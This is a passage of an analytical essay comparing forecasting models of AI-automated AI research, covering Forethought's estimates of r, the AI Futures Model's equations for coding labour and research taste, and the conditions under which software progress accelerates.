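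Part of the remaining gap between 4 and 2.2 comes from comparing different things. The 4 includes the extra copies a company can run when AI becomes cheaper to run, whereas the survey was only about better researchers. Without those copies, the forecast's assumption is 10^(0.3 × 1.5), or 2.8. Davidson also pointed out that Greenblatt's guess assumes a company uses some of its gains for more copies and faster thinking, which would narrow the gap again. He said the gap might mean that he had given too much weight to ability, though the commenter who found the error thought 4 was within the range of reasonable uncertainty.

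Even so, the survey suggests a slightly lower N. A speed-up of 2.2 from ability alone corresponds to an N of 1.14, a capability factor of about 1.6 and an r just below one. The machine learning experiments also put r near the threshold. Respondents who judged the pace of a whole company have already allowed for duplicated work, so this estimate needs no correction for λ. But it rests on eight answers and one guess about effective compute, which is too little evidence to tell an r of 1.0 from one of 1.2 or 1.5.

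### Estimates that avoid the conversion

Forethought also estimates r from efficiency gains alone, ignoring any gains in AI ability. This estimate starts from the same 1.4, drops to about one, and ends with a range of one to two. Awkwardly, that is no lower than the main estimate, which includes ability. The first row of the table above also leaves ability out, but gives 0.3. That row assumes that each doubling of training efficiency cuts the cost of running AI by only a factor of 1.4, whereas starting from an r of 1.4 for efficiency alone implies that running costs fall as fast as training costs. If they do, progress might accelerate through extra copies alone, and the treatment of ability would affect how fast it accelerates more than whether it does. The current web version of the forecast renames r as r_cog but keeps the same numbers.

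Other modellers have been more cautious about converting ability into numbers of researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses the same equation for software as Forethought, and considers one case where all progress makes AI cheaper to run and another where it all makes AI more capable. In the second case, it assumes that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the gain in capability, and calls this assumption "potentially questionable". It also says that nobody knows how a single measure of software should weigh capability against efficiency. A proportional rise corresponds to a capability factor of one, which would leave r at 0.6 in Forethought's calculation. Forethought's factor of two is therefore a strong claim about the value of smarter AI, even without any correction for λ.

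A commenter on Forethought's paper similarly complained that combining so many kinds of progress into one number hides the difference between efficiency and quality. That difference matters in Tadepalli's model, where progress accelerates without limit only if two conditions hold. As technology advances, AI has to become more efficient quickly enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Its capability also has to spread to new tasks quickly enough, though this condition is less demanding when progress on one task can make up for slow progress on another. When bottlenecks between tasks are as strong as in a harmonic mean, the second condition is half as demanding as the first.

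Forethought's method adds gains in capability to gains in efficiency, so rapid gains in capability can make up for slow gains in efficiency. In Tadepalli's model they can't, because greater capability stops helping once AI can do nearly every task. Forethought's r of 1.2 comes mostly from capability, so it could overstate the chance of lasting acceleration if Tadepalli's model is right. The methods differ partly because Tadepalli defines capability as the share of tasks that AI can do. A smarter AI that also does each task better would count as more efficient.

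The fixed exponent p also depends on how labour and computing power combine. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the concern that the two might be complements, so that a shortage of one limits what more of the other can do. If they combine as a harmonic mean with equal weights, for example, unlimited labour could at most double research effort, which would make progress only 1.5 times as fast with λ at 0.6. An AI that ran better experiments on the same chips could exceed that limit, and its gain would then have no parallel equivalent, because no number of extra copies could match it.

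The starting value of 1.4 may need revising too. Earlier estimates of r for language models were based on software efficiency growing about threefold a year. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI's best guess is now about tenfold, with an 80 percent range from twofold to fiftyfold. Epoch AI expects this faster growth to raise the estimates of r several times over, although the increase in the logarithmic growth rate would only double them.

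The same article gives a reason to lower them. Some algorithms help much more when developers use more computing power, so part of what looks like research progress may come from scaling up a few old ideas. If so, researchers with a fixed supply of chips would find improvements much more slowly than past progress suggests. In one study of language models, two such innovations accounted for most of a 20,000-fold gain in efficiency. They were the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. However, the study extrapolated the 20,000-fold gain from experiments that used at least 100,000 times less computing power than the scale the figure applies to, and better data may explain a large part of the gains instead.

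Forethought's reduction from 3 to 1.7 already allows for some of this effect, but it is based on computer vision data. If the right reduction for language models were twice as large, r would fall to about 0.6 with a capability factor of two, and about 0.9 even with a factor of three. The correction for λ would then be too small to restore acceleration.

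## A forecast that keeps research judgement outside the penalty

The AI Futures Project avoids converting ability into copies. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, it criticises Forethought for expressing everything as gains in the number of parallel workers, which it considers a "much less natural unit" than the quality of research taste. Its own AI Futures Model has a separate term for taste, which multiplies the pace of research without any discount. Coding, the model's other skill, faces both the parallelization penalty and a limit from computing power.

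The forecast has three stages, all modelled with the same equations. In the first, AI takes over all of a company's coding, a milestone the forecasters call the automated coder. In the second, AI's research taste improves until it matches that of the company's best researcher. In the third, AI does all the research and improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. The forecasters expect further gains in coding to matter less and less because the company runs short of computing power for experiments, so a very fast third stage usually depends on research taste.

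### From coding labour to software progress

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, wrote out the main equations in a comment on the forecast after discussing the model with its developers. The first step adds up coding labour across many tasks, and AI can do more of them as effective compute rises. The tasks that people still have to do limit the total more strongly than they would in a harmonic mean. If AI does 90 percent of the tasks using negligible resources and the programmers spread themselves over the remaining 10 percent, those tasks get ten times as much attention and coding labour rises about 32-fold.

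The second step raises coding labour to the power λ, which is about 0.5 in this model, so the 32-fold rise counts as a 5.6-fold one. Kwa calls the result serial coding labour, the factor by which the original programmers would have to speed up to get as much done.

The third step combines coding labour, L, with computing power for experiments, C, to give what Kwa calls experiment throughput, X:

X = [w·(C^0.65)^ρ + (1 − w)·(L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

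The weight on computing power is w, and both inputs are measured relative to today's. Computing power has its own diminishing returns, so ten times as many chips for experiments count as about 4.5 times as many. The exponent ρ (rho) determines how well one input can make up for a shortage of the other. A ρ of zero would give the kind of blend Forethought uses, in which extra labour always helps, and a ρ of −1 would give a weighted harmonic mean. The forecasters' median is −0.155, which is close to Forethought's blend for small changes but limits how much coding labour alone can achieve.

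The last step multiplies throughput by taste, T, to give research effort, which then drives software progress:

dS/dt = T·X·S^(1−β)

T is the company's average research taste, scaled so that the median human researcher's taste is one. Better software raises effective compute, which lets AI do more coding tasks and also improves its taste. The model assumes that multiplying effective compute by a given factor always raises AI's taste by the same number of standard deviations on the human scale. Each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.53, which follows from the estimate that the best researcher in a thousand has 3.7 times the median taste.

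### A hundred times the coders or 3.7 times the taste

A hundredfold rise in coding labour counts as only tenfold once λ applies, and the shortage of computing power reduces it further. The size of this second reduction is very uncertain. The forecasters' 90 percent range for the research speedup from unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is about 20, which implies a w of 0.63.

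With that value, a tenfold cut in computing power would slow research to about 38 percent of its current pace, close to the 40 percent that Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed for AI 2027. The next table uses the same value to compare coding labour with taste, holding computing power for experiments fixed.

| Change | Pace of software progress |
|---|---|
| 100 times as much coding labour | 2.1 times |
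| 100 times as much coding labour, with no parallelization penalty (λ = 1) | 3.9 times |
| Unlimited coding labour | 20 times |
| 3.7 times the research taste | 3.7 times |

Matching a 3.7-fold gain in taste would take about 6,600 times as much coding labour. That multiple would fall to about 170 if unlimited coding labour could speed up research 201 times. If it could only double the speed of research, no amount would match the gain.

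The advantage of taste comes mostly from avoiding the computing bottleneck, and less from avoiding the parallelization penalty. Removing the penalty entirely raises the value of a hundredfold increase in coding labour only from 2.1 to 3.9. We can also see this by putting the same 3.7-fold gain in different places in the equation.

| Where a 3.7-fold gain in ability goes | Pace of software progress |
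|---|---|
| Into coding labour, with λ applied | 1.3 times |
| Into coding labour, without λ | 1.6 times |
| Outside throughput, with λ applied | 1.9 times |
| Outside throughput, without λ (the model's choice for taste) | 3.7 times |

Taste can reasonably be put outside the computing bottleneck, because better taste yields more progress from the same experiments, as having more chips would. The case for exempting it from λ is weaker, since researchers with equally good taste would tend to choose the same experiments. The model doesn't account for this overlap, so the exemption is right only if the 3.7 figure applies to a whole company of top researchers.

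The equation also leaves out any benefit from having more researchers choose experiments. A company with a million AI researchers has the same T as a company with a thousand equally good ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland's breakdown for AI 2027 included this benefit, and if it is real, the model underestimates the value of extra copies.

### When taste alone makes progress accelerate

The forecasters ask whether AI that improves its own taste could speed up progress without more chips or better coding. They call this a taste-only singularity. In their equations, the answer depends on β, the difficulty exponent, and m, the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles.

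With training compute fixed, effective compute rises in proportion to software, S, so taste is proportional to S^m. With throughput fixed as well, the equation for software becomes:

growth rate of S = constant × S^(m − β)

Progress accelerates if m is larger than β, because taste then improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. If m is smaller, each improvement in taste still speeds up research, but by too little to offset the growing difficulty.

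The forecasters express this as the time research takes to double in speed through taste alone. Taste doubles each time software improves by a factor of 2^(1/m), and that improvement changes the growth rate of software by a factor of 2^(1 − β/m). Each doubling of taste therefore takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before. In the median case, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315, so each doubling takes about 20 percent longer than the last.

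The uncertainty around that median is large. With Lifland's parameters, successive doublings got faster in 38 percent of simulations. In 17 percent, they sped up at least as sharply as the group had assumed for AI 2027, where each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. A speedup that sharp requires m to be at least twice β.

λ does not appear in this condition. Forethought's corresponding condition, p > β, does depend on λ, and Forethought's median values met it. So the forecast that exempts ability from the penalty is less optimistic about acceleration than the one that seems to apply it. The reason is that the AI Futures Project expects ability to rise more slowly. An m of 0.248 means that a tenfold increase in effective compute makes research 1.8 times as fast through better taste, while Forethought's assumptions imply a factor of 2.8 from ability alone.

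The lower figure agrees reasonably well with Greenblatt's guess that two to three tenfold increases in effective compute separate a median researcher from the best of a thousand. With m at 0.248, a 3.7-fold rise in taste takes about a 200-fold increase in effective compute, or 2.3 tenfold increases. The forecasters based their estimate on how quickly AI systems had moved through the human range on various measures, and they think this estimate accounts for most of the change since AI 2027.

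Progress can still be fast without a taste-only singularity, because the company keeps buying chips and AI keeps getting better at coding. In the median simulation with Lifland's parameters, going from the automated coder to superintelligence takes about five years. Lifland's own median forecast is shorter, at about two years, and Kokotajlo's is about one and a half. Lifland's reasons include automated chip production and the possibility that a company with vast amounts of labour would switch to research that needs less computing power.

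### The 2026 revisions

The forecasters have updated the model twice in 2026. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August, the AI Futures Project revised its estimates of taste after seeing an unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research, a new organisation. According to Brendan Halstead, who also works on the forecasting model, the evaluation's preliminary results put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 level with expert humans on research-taste tasks with verifiable answers.

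Two parameters determine m. The taste slope measures how quickly AI moves up the human scale as effective compute rises, and the second parameter is the ratio of top to median taste. Lifland raised his slope from 2.1 to 2.3 and his ratio from 3.7 to 4. The next table shows roughly what the new estimates imply if we scale December's m in proportion and keep β and everything else at December's median values.

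| Estimates | Taste slope | Top-to-median ratio | Implied m | Each doubling of taste takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before the revision | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.25 | 20 percent longer |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 0.29 | 7 percent longer |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.36 | 8 percent shorter |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4 | 0.38 | 11 percent shorter |

By this calculation, Lifland is now just short of the threshold and the other two are past it. But the three may disagree about β, which would change the last column. The table mainly shows how small a difference is enough to cross the threshold. The median estimates differ by less than half, and they depend on small surveys and one evaluation that the public cannot yet check.

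The August version also makes very fast progress less likely by adding a delay. A better algorithm doesn't improve an AI's taste until the company has trained a new model with it. In the first version, software improvements took effect immediately, so the loop between taste and software could run faster than any real company could retrain its models.

### An earlier simulation with diminishing returns to taste

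The same group had previously simulated research in more detail, and in that simulation taste did have diminishing returns. *Pseudocode for the model* describes a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. Each takes a certain amount of time to design, program, run and analyse, and would improve algorithms by a certain factor. The model represents a company as ten research teams, each of which can run up to three experiments at once.

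A team with taste T picks T experiments at random and runs the one with the largest gain relative to the working time it requires. As AI improves, every part of an experiment gets faster except running it.

The benefit of taste then depends on how much experiments differ in value. For illustration, suppose their value follows a lognormal distribution in which an experiment one standard deviation above the median is 2.7 times as valuable as the median. If we ignore the experiments that teams have already used up, the average value of the chosen experiment rises as follows.

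| Taste (T) | Average value of the chosen experiment |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 8.2 |

The first tenfold rise in T makes the average experiment 3.4 times as valuable, and the second multiplies its value by only a further 2.4. Each gain would be larger if experiments differed more in value. But once a team can compare the whole pool, it always finds the best remaining experiment, so more taste adds nothing.

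In this simulation, a team with T = 12 gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as a team that chooses at random. In the later model, that team's taste would be 3.7, so 12 and 3.7 describe the same team in different units. Taste has diminishing returns when measured by the number of options a researcher can compare, but not when measured by the value of what she picks.

The choice of unit matters when we project how AI will improve. If more effective compute mainly lets AI consider more candidate experiments, the value of its choices will rise more and more slowly, and m will fall as AI improves. The later model keeps m constant until AI approaches the limits of taste, which assumes that better AI will also think of experiments that were not in the old pool, or judge experiments in ways that comparing more random candidates can't match.

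The earlier simulation also ranked experiments without considering how long they take to run. It therefore measured skill at saving researchers' time, whereas the current model measures skill at using experiments well.

### Whose taste counts

Kwa doubted that a company's taste is the average of its researchers' taste. In the model, AI replaces the judgement of any researcher it surpasses, and T is the average taste after these replacements. An AI with the taste of the median researcher would replace the judgement of the weaker half of the staff and raise the average by only about 12 percent. An AI as good as the best of a thousand researchers would multiply the average by about 3.4.

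By this average, the best researcher in every thousand contributes about 0.4 percent of a company's taste. Kwa thought that such people contribute far more, because they set the direction for everyone else. If so, the company already gets much of the benefit of excellent taste, so AI that matches its best people will add less. In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland treated a real company's effective taste as halfway between median and top on a multiplicative scale. If that is true today, AI at the top human level would speed up research 1.9 times instead of 3.4.

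The developers agreed that a plain average wasn't the best choice but said they had run out of time to change it. They thought a more realistic version would be complicated, because it would have to track how much computing power each human and AI researcher controls. They also don't model people and AI improving each other's judgement.

The objection matters a lot for the second stage of the forecast but little for the third. Once AI has better taste than every human, the whole company uses the AI's judgement, and T no longer depends on how its staff were averaged. The condition for a taste-only singularity stays the same.

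### Taste far above the human range

The more serious doubt about the third stage is whether taste keeps growing at the same rate beyond the best human. Kwa said he had no idea whether a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would find ideas 50 times as good. With m at 0.248, getting from the best human to that level would take about a 40,000-fold increase in effective compute, so the forecast extends the trend far beyond any available data.

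The developers replied that the model includes limits on taste, so its growth eventually slows, and that a constant gain per standard deviation is a good approximation around the human range. They pointed to their survey of 12 people, which covered only human researchers. They advised taking the survey "with a huge grain of salt".

Some forecasts depend less on this assumption. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a deliberately conservative model based on the AI Futures Model. In most of its simulations, research output rises between 300-fold and 3,000-fold by 2035. The paper concludes that current trends in computing power and automation would probably produce extremely powerful AI even without the superhuman research taste that drives the AI Futures Model.

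### One penalty for people and AI

The model applies the same λ to human and AI coders. Kwa suggested that AI researchers might coordinate better than people, or learn to run experiments with less computing power, and so face smaller penalties. The developers agreed that the penalties should ideally differ for humans and AIs.

Changing λ would not change the forecast much. If it were 0.8 for AI, a hundredfold rise in coding labour would speed up research about 3.1 times instead of 2.1. More efficient experiments would matter more, because they would ease the computing bottleneck. Kwa questioned whether an equation based on guesses about human companies could be trusted at extreme amounts of labour. He was also unsure whether more efficient experiments would differ from better taste.

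Kwa doubts the model's whole structure, which sorts every skill into coding or taste. He suggested that the two might be ends of a continuous range, from small tasks to large ones. An engineer who finds a way to test an idea with a tenth of the chips could count as a better coder or as a researcher with better taste. With the values used above, making her coding ten times as productive would speed up research by less than 50%, while making her experiments ten times as informative would speed it up tenfold.

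### Where taste comes from

In the model, AI's taste depends only on effective compute. One commenter on the forecast argued that taste is a set of rules of thumb about which experiments will be informative, and that researchers can learn those rules only from their own or other people's experiments. Textbooks and interviews with experts could give an AI a good start. But as research moves into new areas, old rules of thumb stop applying and have to be replaced.

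To see what this would change, suppose we extend the model slightly so that AI gains taste in proportion to the number of experiments it runs and how much it learns from each, and loses taste in proportion to how fast software is changing. Faster progress then reduces taste faster, while the number of chips still limits the supply of new experience. If AI gets better at learning from each experiment in proportion to S^s, the growth rate of software eventually becomes proportional to S^((s − β)/2).

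Progress would then accelerate only if s exceeded β, so AI's efficiency at learning from experiments replaces m in the original condition. If that efficiency did not improve, each tenfold improvement in software would cut its growth rate by about 30 percent, compared with about 14 percent in the model's median case. The commenter also considered this efficiency central and asked how quickly research taste goes out of date, which nobody seems to have measured.

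Another commenter thought experience could also support the forecast, because AI coding tools let researchers run more experiments, which should improve people's own research taste faster than before. But a company that already uses all its chips would get this benefit mainly by running more, smaller experiments.
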